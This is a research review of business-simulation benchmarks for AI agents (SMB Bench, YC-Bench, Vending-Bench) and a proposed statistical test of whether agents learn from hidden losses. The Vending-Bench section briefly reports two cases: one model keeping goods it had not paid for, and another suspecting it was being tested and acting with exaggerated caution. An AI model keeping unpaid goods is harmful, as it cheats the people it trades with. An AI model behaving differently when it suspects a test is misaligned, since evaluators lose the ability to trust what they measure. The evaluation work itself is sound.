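The agent buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over a simulated 90-day quarter. The business sells 18 to 20 perishable items to walk-in shoppers and also supplies six restaurants and caterers (its "accounts") at agreed prices. Each morning is a new conversation, in which the agent sees a summary of the business and the notebook it has kept. It can make up to 60 tool calls to search the sales records, compare suppliers' offers, place orders and edit its notes. When it ends the morning, the simulator runs the rest of the day by fixed rules.

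If there is too little stock to fill an account's order and the agent has switched on protection for that account, the simulator buys the missing goods at a local market for about 2.54 times the wholesale price. Without protection, the account receives less than it ordered, and the wholesaler pays compensation of 5% of the missing goods' value.

Leaving protection off saves a little money each day but can lose more in later orders. Suppose an account orders $100 of produce a day, which costs the wholesaler $60, and a tenth of each order is missing. Buying that tenth locally costs $15.24 and brings in $10, a loss of $5.24, while leaving it out costs 50 cents. Over three weeks, an agent saves about $100 by leaving protection off. But in some versions of the simulation, accounts react to short deliveries, and after three weeks of 10% shortfalls they cut their orders by two thirds. In this example,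 the wholesaler then loses about $27 of gross profit a day, which cancels the saving within four days.

Empty shelves cause an unrecorded loss, as in the strawberry example. If a product sold 9,000 grams on a day when its shelf was empty for 8 of the 16 selling hours, demand was probably closer to 18,000 grams. The records include the hours out of stock, so an agent can make this correction, though it may not do so.

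Each of the six businesses has three versions. In normal quarters, accounts do not react to short deliveries. In customer-loss quarters they do, and in supplier-shock quarters the cheapest supplier also becomes less reliable from Day 21. Everything the agent can see on the first day is the same in all three versions, so it cannot yet tell which one it is in.

Bansal and colleagues also ran three reference policies that do not use a language model:

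- The fixed buying rule estimates demand from the past 14 days, corrects for empty shelves, and orders enough to last until delivery plus a day and a half. It buys locally only when the price is close to the contract price, and it never changes. Its average profit is $6,412 a quarter.
- The scripted expert follows wholesalers' usual practice and protects every account from the first day. It averages $10,795.
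- The solver knows the future and averages $16,923.

The fixed rule has a built-in correction for empty shelves, the expert has built-in protection, and the solver can look ahead, so none of these policies has to discover a delayed loss. A model could match the first two just by following good practices from the start, so a high profit does not show that it learned anything during the quarter.

### Profits with and without delayed losses

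Each of the 16 models played all 18 tasks three times, which produced 859 valid results. Only three models averaged more profit than the fixed buying rule, and every model finished at least $3,000 below the scripted expert. The table gives average profits for some of the models. Its last column is the difference between normal quarters and the other two versions of the same businesses.

| Buyer | All tasks | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters | Difference |
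|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 | $3,594 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 | $2,465 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,905 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 | $5,459 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5,404 | $10,331 | $2,941 | $7,390 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $12,741 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 | $16,171 |
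| Grok 4.7 | −$4,722 | $5,711 | −$9,939 | $15,650 |

Several models that ran a normal business competently lost heavily when accounts reacted. Claude Opus 5.5 earned nearly as much as the fixed rule in normal quarters but about $7,900 less than the rule in quarters when accounts reacted. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best normal quarters of any model but only matched the fixed rule in quarters with delayed losses. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon narrowly beat the rule in those quarters, and the 95% intervals for their advantage as a share of sales start just above zero.

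An analysis of 485 runs from nine of the models suggests that one common mistake was buying too little. All nine bought 5% to 42% less produce by weight than the fixed rule did, and runs that bought less tended to earn less.

### From a note to an order

The agents often bought less than their own notes implied. In 136 cases, an agent wrote a numerical forecast of demand for a product, and in 107 of them (78.7%) it stocked less than 60% of that forecast. These cases are a tiny fraction of the nearly 800,000 occasions on which an agent could have written a forecast, and agents may write forecasts mainly for products already causing trouble. Stocking somewhat less than expected demand can also be sensible when goods spoil.

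Bansal and colleagues could check whether restocking would have been profitable because the simulator can return to any morning and rerun the quarter with different orders. They looked at weeks in which a product had been out of stock for at least 25% of store hours and the agent's notes called for more. GPT-6 Astra raised its orders in 3 of 26 such cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 5 of 24. In one run, Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven straight days, planned a "modest increase", and then ran out on nine of the next ten days. Placing the orders that the notes called for raised the value of the quarter by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, which is large compared with the profit of about 3% that a competent buyer makes in this business.

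Agents found it harder to trace the loss of customers. Across the nine models, accounts reacted to short deliveries in 323 quarters. In 69 of these (21.4%), the agent linked falling orders to its own earlier shortfalls in its notes or visible reasoning. In 12 quarters (3.7%), about one in six of those 69, it also acted on the cause fully and promptly by protecting all six accounts within three mornings. In the other 254 quarters, the agent never wrote down the cause, which makes failed attribution a more common problem here than the knowing-doing gap.

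Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never protected every account within three mornings. Orders from its unprotected accounts fell by more than 80%. In one business, it noted that eight days of records showed no effect of shortfalls on later orders, and decided to leave protection off until one appeared. Eight days are too few to reveal a loss that builds up over three weeks. Grok came to the same conclusion in the normal version of that business, where it happened to be right. At the end of the customer-loss quarter, its notes still listed customers' sensitivity to shortfalls as unverified.

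In one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 noted on Day 33 that orders were shrinking and attributed this to outside demand. It recognised the effect of its shortfalls and switched on protection on Day 71, more than five weeks later.

In the clearest success, a Gemini 4 Argon run, the agent protected only two of its six accounts on Day 2. By Day 10, orders from the other four had fallen by 40% to 50%, while the two protected accounts still ordered as much as before. The agent compared the groups and protected the remaining four that morning. An agent that protects every account from the start avoids the loss but can't make this comparison, so it never finds out whether protection was necessary.

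### Had the agents learned?

Gemini 4 Argon had full protection by Day 14 in every customer-loss quarter, and GPT-6 Astra had nearly full protection on average. These two models had little left to change and few shortfalls to explain, so the 3.7% figure is not a fair measure of them. But the rate is still at most 5% when all their quarters are excluded.

The matched versions give a better test. If an agent learns that its customers are leaving, it should increase protection more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones. The table shows the average share of account orders with protection on Day 14 and the change by Day 88, in percentage points.

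| Model | Day 14, customer loss | Day 14, normal | Change, customer loss | Change, normal | Difference in change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 (0 to 0) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.5% | 77.5% | +2.7 | +5.0 | −2.4 (−9.7 to +4.2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52.0% | 52.6% | +9.3 | +2.5 | +6.8 (−2.8 to +17.9) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.5% | 19.5% | +25.7 | +5.4 | +20.2 (−3.8 to +44.2) |
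| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.3% | 13.4% | +13.2 | +25.6 | −12.4 (−34.8 to +9.8) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | +11.1 | +1.5 | +9.6 (−3.0 to +26.3) |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.1% | 5.3% | −2.4 | −0.6 | −1.9 (−6.9 to +3.0) |

None of the 15 models with these data has an interval entirely above zero. Claude Fable 5.1's protection rose by 13 points in customer-loss quarters, but this is not evidence of learning, because it rose by 26 points in normal ones. The intervals are wide, though, because each model had only 18 runs of each kind. The result for Claude Fable 5.2 is compatible with both no adaptation and a great deal of it.

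The test also misses anything an agent learned in the first two weeks. By Day 14, GPT-6 Astra already had 16 points more protection in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones, although both began with the same information. This may be early learning, but Bansal and colleagues give no interval for the difference, so it could be chance. Gemini 4 Carbon protected everyone in both types of quarter, which suggests a cautious habit.

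Written records don't show everything an agent had worked out, partly because most AI companies release only a summary of a model's reasoning. In 91 cases, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote in their notebooks why they had held back an order, but the reason never appeared in the summaries. DeepSeek's full reasoning, which is public, included the reason for 43 of 45 such decisions. More agents may therefore have linked the falling orders to their own shortfalls than the 21.4% figure suggests.

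Protecting all six accounts within three mornings is also a narrow definition of a good response. An agent could order more stock to avoid short deliveries, or protect only its largest accounts. Agents made broad changes to their protection partway through 20% of quarters with reacting accounts, compared with 11% of normal quarters, so more of them responded in some way than the strict count includes.

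The correct explanation depends on how the simulator was designed. Bansal and colleagues considered seven kinds of quarter and dropped four, including one with a fall in outside demand, because they did too little damage in most of the businesses. When Claude Opus 5.5 blamed outside demand, it was wrong partly because the researchers had removed that possibility. A real wholesaler would have to consider a fall in demand, and real restaurants might be more or less forgiving than the simulated ones.

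### Training an agent to keep to its decisions

Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to do the job better. Copying successful agents had worked poorly in an earlier attempt with a related model. After training on 65,235 tool calls from the most profitable runs, that model broke down in 17 of 24 test runs, mostly because of badly formed commands, and never beat the run it started from.

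In the second method, the model practiced on archived runs. The researchers restored a run to a morning between Day 60 and Day 85 and let the model finish the quarter four times from that point. A continuation earned a reward only if it made more profit than the original run. Training used 64 continuations from four businesses. The researchers used a fifth business to choose settings and kept the sixth for a final test of 12 quarters.

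| Final test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the effect of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Times per quarter it switched protection off | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The trained model understood empty shelves no better than before, but it kept to its decisions more consistently. This is some evidence that training can improve what an agent does without changing what it can state. The gain in profit was $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. On the fifth business, the trained model led only because one untrained run broke down and received a score of −$25,000, and the untrained model did better among completed quarters.

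The experiment is also weak evidence of whether a model can discover a hidden loss, because both versions of the model had rules that the researchers had already worked out from the records. These rules were instructions to protect every account from the first day and a formula for correcting sales when shelves were empty.

In its worst quarter, the untrained model abandoned a good rule on little evidence. One account placed a normal order after a short delivery of onions, and the model concluded that shortfalls did not affect this customer. It calculated that protection cost more than the compensation and issued 31 instructions over two days to switch protection off. The calculation was correct except that it ignored customers' reactions to shortfalls, and the simulator deducted $4,177 for lost future orders.

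The trained model learned to keep customer protection on, but not to keep enough stock to do so cheaply. It spent $11,868 a quarter at the expensive local market, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Nearly 90% of its spending there went on goods it could have bought earlier from a wholesaler on credit.

### Well-paying clients with hidden extra work

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts language agents in charge of a startup with $200,000 and eight employees for a simulated year. The agent earns money by accepting tasks from six clients. About a third of the tasks come from clients who offer high pay but at least triple the work once the agent has accepted, so it almost always misses the deadline. It then receives nothing and pays a penalty of 35% of the promised reward. The simulator never identifies these clients, so the agent must infer which ones they are from its failures.

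These clients resemble the bad decks because an attractive payment hides a loss. They are closer to deck A than to deck B, however, since nearly all their tasks fail. The agent can also look up each client's successes and failures with one command, as its instructions advise. These clients should therefore be much easier to detect than a loss that comes on one card in ten.

Many agents still failed to avoid these clients. He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Half of the models accepted tasks from these clients at a rate above the clients' 32% share of the market, so they were worse at avoiding them than an agent that ignored client names. In about two thirds of runs, the agent kept no list of clients to avoid. The three best models, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, accepted such tasks at about a quarter of the rate of the next best model, and each finished with more than $1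 million on average. Seven of the 12 models ended below their starting capital.

He and colleagues attribute 47% of bankruptcies to a failure to detect these clients. But they report 14 bankruptcies in 36 runs, and no whole number out of 14 rounds to 47%. The figure may be a share of failed tasks, which they also broke down by cause. Bankruptcy is also a crude measure because it misses losses that other earnings cover. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 12 of the bad tasks in a run and failed all of them, but it earned enough elsewhere to finish with an average of $394,000.

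Some agents wrote down the right rule and then broke it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noted that it should work on one task at a time, then accepted four on the next turn and averaged about seven at once over the run. He and colleagues treat this as a gap between reasoning and execution. But the instructions also told agents to run several tasks at once when possible, so Sonnet may have been following them instead of its note. Grok 4.20 is a clearer case. It accepted a task from a client with a success rate of zero when it had only enough money for six more days. Even Claude Opus 4.6 once accepted a task from a client it had blacklisted.

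### Vending machines

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) is the best-known simulated business, in which agents run a vending machine. Every model tested had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long digressions, and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) filled up, so lost memory is unlikely to explain most of them.

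In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the benchmark, the agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is its final bank balance. Epoch AI's guide, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands among the additions. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn.

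A high balance can come from behaviour unrelated to hidden losses. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428 and kept goods it had not paid for.

A low balance can be misleading too. Claude Fable 5.2, third in SMB Bench, came only twelfth here, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model recalled the paper about the benchmark and suspected it was being tested. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, and it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its caution may partly reflect its suspicion, in which case the score is a weaker guide to how it would run a real vending machine.

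### Forgetting or failing to update

In business simulations, an agent may repeat a losing choice because it no longer has the evidence against it, or because it has the evidence and doesn't use it. SMB Bench rejects any single note longer than 4,000 bytes, and Gemini 4 Argon often tried to rewrite its whole notebook at once. After such a rejection, it saved its notes on the same day only 44% of the time. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days without saving anything, and those runs scored far below its average. Each morning began without the previous day's conversation, so the agent lost anything from it that it had not saved. By contrast, when GPT-6 Astra recorded a shortage and did not order more, it still had the note the next morning.

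YC-Bench removes everything older than 20 turns from the agent's history, except a page of notes that the agent sees on every turn. He et al. found that use of this page was the strongest predictor of success, but good agents may simply write more notes. Notes alone were also not enough, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them more often than GLM-5 and finished with less than a tenth as much money. Longer histories did not reliably help either. Three of four models did best with 30 turns of history and the fourth with 20, and all four did worse with more.

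Earlier text in its context can keep an agent in a bad habit. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents long tasks in which they had to discover hidden rules, such as how traits pass between generations of an alien species. The agents often settled on an early assumption and kept testing small variations of it, which the paper calls in-context locking. The paper also shows that the word choices of one model, GLM-4.5, became more predictable as a task went on, but this is weak evidence of locking because an agent that was learning the rules would also become more predictable.

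As a remedy, they deleted the agent's history when it was nearly full and told the agent to reread its own notes. This worked better than allowing more steps. The ordinary version also dropped its oldest messages after a certain point, but it didn't remind the agent to consult its notes, so the reminder may have helped as much as the deletion.

Deleting history can also hurt performance. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly older models on tasks such as keeping several account balances up to date. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the models had the full history and by about 50% when the history was shortened. Every step in these tasks depends on earlier results and there is no bad strategy to abandon, so forgetting removes information the agent needs and has little benefit.

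Wang, An and colleagues (2026) provide the most careful evidence on how past failures affect an agent in *The Cost of Failure*. They tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a text simulation of household chores. They paused the model partway through a task and added failed actions to its history, such as attempts to do something impossible, together with the error messages, without changing the state of the house or the number of remaining moves. One added failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8.

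Part of this effect came from the extra length, since neutral text of the same length also lowered success. The failures lowered it by a further 1.9 to 3.8 points. Removing one real failure from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points, but in a different set of runs, so the second removal did not necessarily matter more.

An invalid command usually contains little that the agent needs later, but a loss of 1,250 is the main evidence against the 100 option. A short tally could keep the loss amounts and drop the surrounding text, but Wang and colleagues did not test financial losses or summaries of this kind.

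## What would a sound test need?

Published guidance covers only parts of such a test. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) repeated five classic cognitive science experiments on language models and noted that the field had no standard methods for doing this. In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, released draft practices for automated benchmarks, which it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start and measure its components separately. However, it excludes tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, and a test for hidden losses is both.

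For agents, the Network refers readers to Zhu, Jin and colleagues' *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Their main rule is that an agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they examined broke this rule. In one set of airline customer-service tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Similarly, an agent that always picks the safest-looking option could pass a test for hidden losses without learning from them.

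The example test below is our own proposal, as are the remedies for which we name no source. Nobody has run it yet.

### How much evidence an ideal learner needs

An agent can't learn from a loss that hasn't happened. If each draw has an independent one-in-ten chance of a loss, the probability of no loss in 22 draws is $0.9^{22} \approx 0.10$. A test that stopped after 22 draws would therefore wrongly count about one agent in ten as ignoring losses when it had not had any. With 44 draws, that share falls to about 1%.

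Some losses are harder to see because they only lower the average of very noisy results. Suppose results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, and a learner wants to know whether the mean is +5 or −5. A result $x$ changes the logarithm of the odds in favour of +5 by

$$\ln\frac{p(x\mid +5)}{p(x\mid -5)} = \frac{(x+5)^2-(x-5)^2}{2\times 50^2} = \frac{x}{250}.$$

Even a result of +50 adds only 0.2 nats to the log-odds, which raises the odds by 22%. (A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit.) If the mean is +5, the average draw adds 5/250 = 0.02 nats. To move from even odds to 20 to 1, a learner needs $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, or about 150 draws. If the mean is −5, the calculation is the same with the signs reversed.

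Even after 150 draws, bad luck will leave half of all runs with evidence weaker than 20 to 1. It takes about 410 draws before 90% of runs have evidence that strong, so a 100-round test with these payoffs would mostly measure luck.

The same calculation works for the results a single agent has seen. We propose counting an agent as slow only from the round at which an ideal learner with the same history would reach odds of 20 to 1.

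Some studies already compare models with an ideal learner. *BayesBench* (2026) compares a model's beliefs after each new piece of evidence with those of a rational learner, and found that the updates of seven models occasionally matched the ideal ones. Deb and Krishnan gave their reference policy only the observations that the agent received. They disclose that the policy still had one advantage, because it knew the true probabilities of each disruption while the agent had only a description in words. Adding a second reference learner without those probabilities would show how much knowing them helps.

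### Good and bad scores for the wrong reasons

A model may do well because it recognises a famous task. Rewording the task helps, and it can change the results. When Bose named a conformity experiment and gave the model an agreeable personality, Llama 3.3 70B followed a wrong majority 46% of the time in the textbook version and 4% of the time in a version with invented content. But a model can also recognise the same structure in a new story, so the payoffs should change too, and in some versions the remembered answer should lose. Each version should also have several stories. Bose used only one per version in some experiments and lists this as a weakness.

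An agent that distrusts every attractive offer will avoid a hidden loss without noticing it, so general caution can look like learning. To tell the two apart, a test needs a matched world that looks the same at the start but has no serious hidden loss, as in the paired businesses of Bansal and colleagues. Before accepting a task, they also checked that an agent could not pass it through blind habits or generous default settings, and that, in four of the six businesses, ignoring the problem cost at least 0.25% of sales. Without such a minimum cost, even an agent that responds perfectly would hardly differ from one that does nothing.

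Poor exploration has the opposite effect and can make an agent that interprets evidence well appear unable to learn. To separate exploration from learning, an experimenter can give every agent the same history, in which a script has already tried all the options. The prompt should present the script's choices as the agent's own, because a record from "the previous buyer" might hide the bias being tested. Schubert and colleagues found that Claude 1.3 stopped favouring good news over bad when the choices belonged to someone else. Some runs should still start without a history, since real agents have to collect their own evidence.

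Agents may also prefer a particular name or letter, or whichever option is listed first. Counterbalancing gives each option each name equally often and lists each option first equally often, so these preferences cancel out in the average. The preferences still add noise, and an experimenter should report results by name and position so that a strong preference is visible.

The format of the memory can matter as much as the model. In experiments by Ho and colleagues, small models learned at different speeds depending on whether they had a list of results, their own reasoning or a short written memory. All three designs had the same payoff schedule for each random seed, which is a good way to keep luck out of such comparisons. A running total also saves the agent from adding up its losses itself. A test should therefore compare a raw history with a summary, and show the total in some runs and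 hide it in others.

Finally, the software that reads the answers can misclassify them. Bose's program at first recorded refusals as unreadable answers because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model wrote curly ones. Those refusals were the main result of the experiment. A test should record refusals and malformed answers in separate categories.

### An example test

The agent buys resin for a small workshop, placing one order per round with either of two invented suppliers, Orvane and Belmic. Each order from Orvane brings in 100, and each order from Belmic brings in 25. Some orders also lead to a repair charge. The agent's goal, stated in the prompt, is to finish with as much money as possible. The prompt also includes the fact that charges occur, but not how often or why. The balance can go below zero, so no run ends early.

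These amounts resemble those of the Iowa Gambling Task, which is useful here but not in a real prompt. Multiplying them all by 0.36 would make them less familiar without changing how they compare.

There are three worlds, which differ only in where the charges come from. The figures in the table are for a charge of 1,250.

| World | Orders charged, Orvane | Orders charged, Belmic | Average result, Orvane | Average result, Belmic | Better supplier |
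|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden loss | 10% | 0% | −25 | +25 | Belmic |
| Harmless | 2% | 0% | +75 | +25 | Orvane |
| Outside loss | 10% | 10% | −25 | −100 | Orvane |

In the hidden-loss world, every order from Orvane leaves the workshop 50 worse off than the better choice would. The same is true of Belmic in the harmless world, so an agent that remembers "avoid the option with high gains and rare large losses" will lose as much in one world as it saves in the other. In the outside-loss world, a faulty machine in the workshop causes the charges, so the agent can't avoid them by changing supplier. Orvane is the better choice there because its orders bring in more.

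Three features of the charges vary independently:

- For the rate, the charge is either 1,250 at the frequencies in the table or 250 at five times those frequencies. The averages stay the same.
- For the delay, the charge arrives either in the same round as the order or 20 rounds later. A delayed charge does not name the order that caused it.
- For visibility, the charge appears either beside the result of the order or only in a separate ledger. The agent can open the ledger at any time without cost.

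The design is factorial, meaning it includes every combination of its factors. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations in each of three worlds, or 24 conditions. With three stories (for instance, a workshop, a clinic and a farm) and four arrangements of name and position, each condition has 12 runs, for 288 runs per model.

Every run begins with a supplied record of 100 orders, 60 from Orvane and 40 from Belmic. When the charge is large, the record for the hidden-loss world has six charges, all on Orvane orders. The record for the harmless world has one, also on an Orvane order. The record for the outside-loss world has six on Orvane orders and four on Belmic orders. Each record ends with fifteen Orvane orders in a row without a charge, so an agent that looks only at recent results sees nothing wrong. The agent then places 100 live orders.

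The supplied records contain enough evidence to justify the right choice. Consider a learner that knows the charge rate for Orvane is either 10% or 2%. Each charge multiplies the odds in favour of 10% by 5, and each order without a charge multiplies them by 0.90/0.98. Six charges in 60 orders therefore give odds of

$$5^{6}\times\left(\frac{0.90}{0.98}\right)^{54}\approx 157$$

to 1 in favour of the higher rate, and one charge in 60 gives odds of 30 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. Forty Belmic orders without a charge are good evidence against an outside cause, because a 10% rate would produce such a record only 1.5% of the time.

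An agent doesn't know these rates in advance and doesn't need to. Orvane is worse than Belmic if more than 6% of Orvane's orders have a charge. After six charges in 60 orders, a learner that started out considering every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would be 93% sure that Orvane's rate is above 6%. After one charge in 60, it would be 89% sure that the rate is below 6%.

When charges are delayed, the record continues for 20 more Orvane orders so that the charges for the first 100 have time to arrive. The charges for those 20 orders then arrive during the first 20 live rounds, and an agent that has just moved to Belmic may wrongly attribute them to its new supplier.

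Two smaller sets of runs would complete the test. In 108 free runs of 200 rounds, the agent would start without a record and have to explore. Another 144 runs would compare three memory formats, each with the running total shown and hidden. The formats are the full record, a tally for each supplier, and the agent's own notes after the record disappears. Together with the main set, these runs would come to about 65,000 orders per model.

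### Asking questions without changing the run

The experimenter asks each question in a copy of the run and then discards the copy, so the question doesn't affect the original run. In the main set, this would happen before live rounds 1, 11, 26 and 51.

| Ability | How to measure it | Correct result in the hidden-loss world |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Ask what an average order from each supplier has earned after all charges | Below zero for Orvane, about +25 for Belmic |
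| Attribution | Ask how likely it is that the charges come from Orvane orders only, and not from something that affects all orders | A high probability, near the ideal learner's 98.5% |
| Stated plan | Ask which supplier should get the next order | Belmic |
| Action | Observe the next order in the original run | Belmic |

Each question needs its own copy of the agent. An agent that has just worked out the average result for each supplier is more likely to recommend the right one, so a shared copy would mix the test of noticing with the test of planning. Asking each question in two copies shows how much the answers vary by chance. One more copy should get an open question, such as how the business is doing, because the attribution question suggests a cause that the agent may not have considered. That makes seven short answers at each of the four points, or 28 per run.

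Questions answered with a number or a name are also easier to score than free-text questions. Deb and Krishnan used a small language model to decide which problems an agent had mentioned in its written reasons. A second grading model gave exactly the same labels 43% of the time, but agreed 89% of the time on the labels that affected the results. The Network recommends checking automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample, and any free-text answers in this test would need that check.

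Summaries of a model's reasoning are a poor substitute for direct questions. The summaries that Bansal and colleagues collected left out reasons for decisions and, in 0.35% of cases, described events unrelated to the task.

### Reference policies and scores

Two scores summarise an agent's choices. The *learning score* is the share of the agent's live orders that go to Belmic in the hidden-loss world minus that share in the harmless world. The *attribution score* subtracts the share in the outside-loss world instead. Both range from −100 to +100 percentage points, and an agent that ignores its results will score about zero on both.

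The next table gives the expected scores of some fixed rules in the runs with a supplied record and a large, immediate, visible charge.

| Rule | Learning score | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Always order from Orvane | 0 | 0 |
| Always order from Belmic | 0 | 0 |
| Leave Orvane for good after its first charge | 0 | 0 |
| Judge Orvane by its last fifteen orders in the record | 0 | 0 |
| Leave Orvane if its orders have lost money in total | 100 | 0 |
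| Choose the supplier with the better average | 100 | 100 |

The fifth rule detects a loss but does not test whether changing supplier would prevent it. Only the last rule gets both scores right, and it needs only addition and division. The arithmetic is deliberately simple, so if a model fails with the full record in front of it, difficulty with the arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason. The copied runs can be used to check this.

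Varying the size of the charge also catches agents that only count charges. Over 60 orders, six charges of 1,250 make Orvane lose money, while six charges of 250 still leave it with an average profit of 75 per order. An agent that leaves after any six charges will be right to leave in the first case but not in the second.

Money can be scored in the same way as in *STOCKTAKE*, where Deb and Krishnan place each agent between a simple rule at 0 and their ideal reference at 1:

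$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{cost of simple rule} - \text{cost of agent}}{\text{cost of simple rule} - \text{cost of reference}}.$$

In one of their episodes, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives Claude a skill of 0.26. In the example's hidden-loss world, the expected result over 100 live orders is −2,500 for always ordering from Orvane and +2,500 for always ordering from Belmic. An agent that switches from Orvane to Belmic after 20 orders has an expected result of +1,500 and a skill of 0.8. Scoring expected results means an agent gets no credit for avoiding charges by luck.

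To reduce the effect of luck further, the test should fix each supplier's outcome for each order number in advance, so that two agents that make the same choice in the same round get the same result. Deb and Krishnan do this with a fixed "event tape" for every episode.

Free runs need a different starting point because each agent collects different evidence. With the large charge, an ideal learner in the hidden-loss world needs about 43 Orvane orders on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the harmless world. Three charges are enough if they come within 24 orders, but not within 30. The learner also needs 29 Belmic orders without a charge to rule out an outside cause with the same confidence. An agent that never tries Belmic can't tell whether the charges come from Orvane or from an outside cause.

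In the free runs, an agent can also earn a learning score without weighing the charges against the gains. An agent that leaves Orvane after the first charge will leave after about 10 orders in the hidden-loss world but much later in the harmless world, which gives it a score of about 20 points. The runs with a supplied record don't have this problem, because every record already contains at least one Orvane charge.

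### Why the run is the unit

It is tempting to treat 9,600 orders from 96 runs as 9,600 pieces of evidence. But an agent that settles on a supplier early will tend to repeat that choice, so most later orders add little. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of all variation that lies between runs. With $m$ orders in each of $n$ runs, the effective number of independent orders is

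$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, the 9,600 orders provide about as much information as 190 independent ones. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses the same kind of correlation to measure how consistent agents are across repeated trials, and shows that reporting a single run can hide large variation. The safest approach is to calculate one number per run and compare those numbers.

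To estimate how many runs the test needs, suppose that 60% of runs change to Belmic in the hidden-loss world and 40% do so in the harmless one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs in each world is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6\bigr]}{(0.6-0.4)^2}\approx 94.$$

The example has 96 runs per world, so it can detect a difference of about 20 points between worlds. For the effect of delay within the hidden-loss world, it compares 48 runs with 48 others and can detect a difference of about 28 points. The advantage of a factorial design is that the same 96 runs also measure the effects of rate and visibility. With only 18 runs on each side, as in the SMB Bench comparison of customer protection, a yes-or-no measure could reliably detect only differences of 42 points or more.

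Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. In an example with coding agents from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. So few runs are enough because each one covers 500 tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) studied a single coding task and made 52 runs of each pairing it compared.

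Every result should also come with a confidence interval. If 24 of 40 runs change supplier, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is 45% to 74%. Even if none change, the true rate could be as high as 9%. For differences between worlds, an experimenter can resample whole runs thousands of times to see how much the difference varies.

Three stories can't represent every business, since an agent may do well in a workshop but badly in a clinic. NIST has tested mixed models, which estimate the variation between test items together with the overall result, on data from 22 language models. It found that mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods. They would help here too, but they wouldn't make up for having so few stories. If the budget allows more runs, new stories would be more useful than repeats of the old ones.

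### When some runs never change

An average time to change is misleading if some agents never change. For example, four of ten runs in the hidden-loss world might change to Belmic after 8, 15, 15 and 40 live rounds, while one breaks down after 30 rounds without a change and five still order from Orvane at round 100. The four that changed took 19.5 rounds on average, which makes the group look quick although half the runs had still not changed by round 100.

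Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and survival analysis is their solution. The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share of runs that have not yet changed by round $t$:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ runs change at round $t_i$ and $n_i$ runs were still under observation and unchanged just before it. Here the share falls to 0.90 at round 8 and to 0.90 × 7/9 = 0.70 at round 15. The broken run then leaves the count, so at round 40 the share falls to 0.70 × 5/6 = 0.58, where it stays. The broken run contributes information for as long as it lasted and nothing afterwards.

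The area under this curve up to round 100 is the average number of rounds before a change, with runs that never change counted as 100. Here it is 66.8. If agents order only from Orvane before the change and only from Belmic after it, each round before the change adds 50 to regret, and the average regret is about 3,340 out of a possible 5,000.

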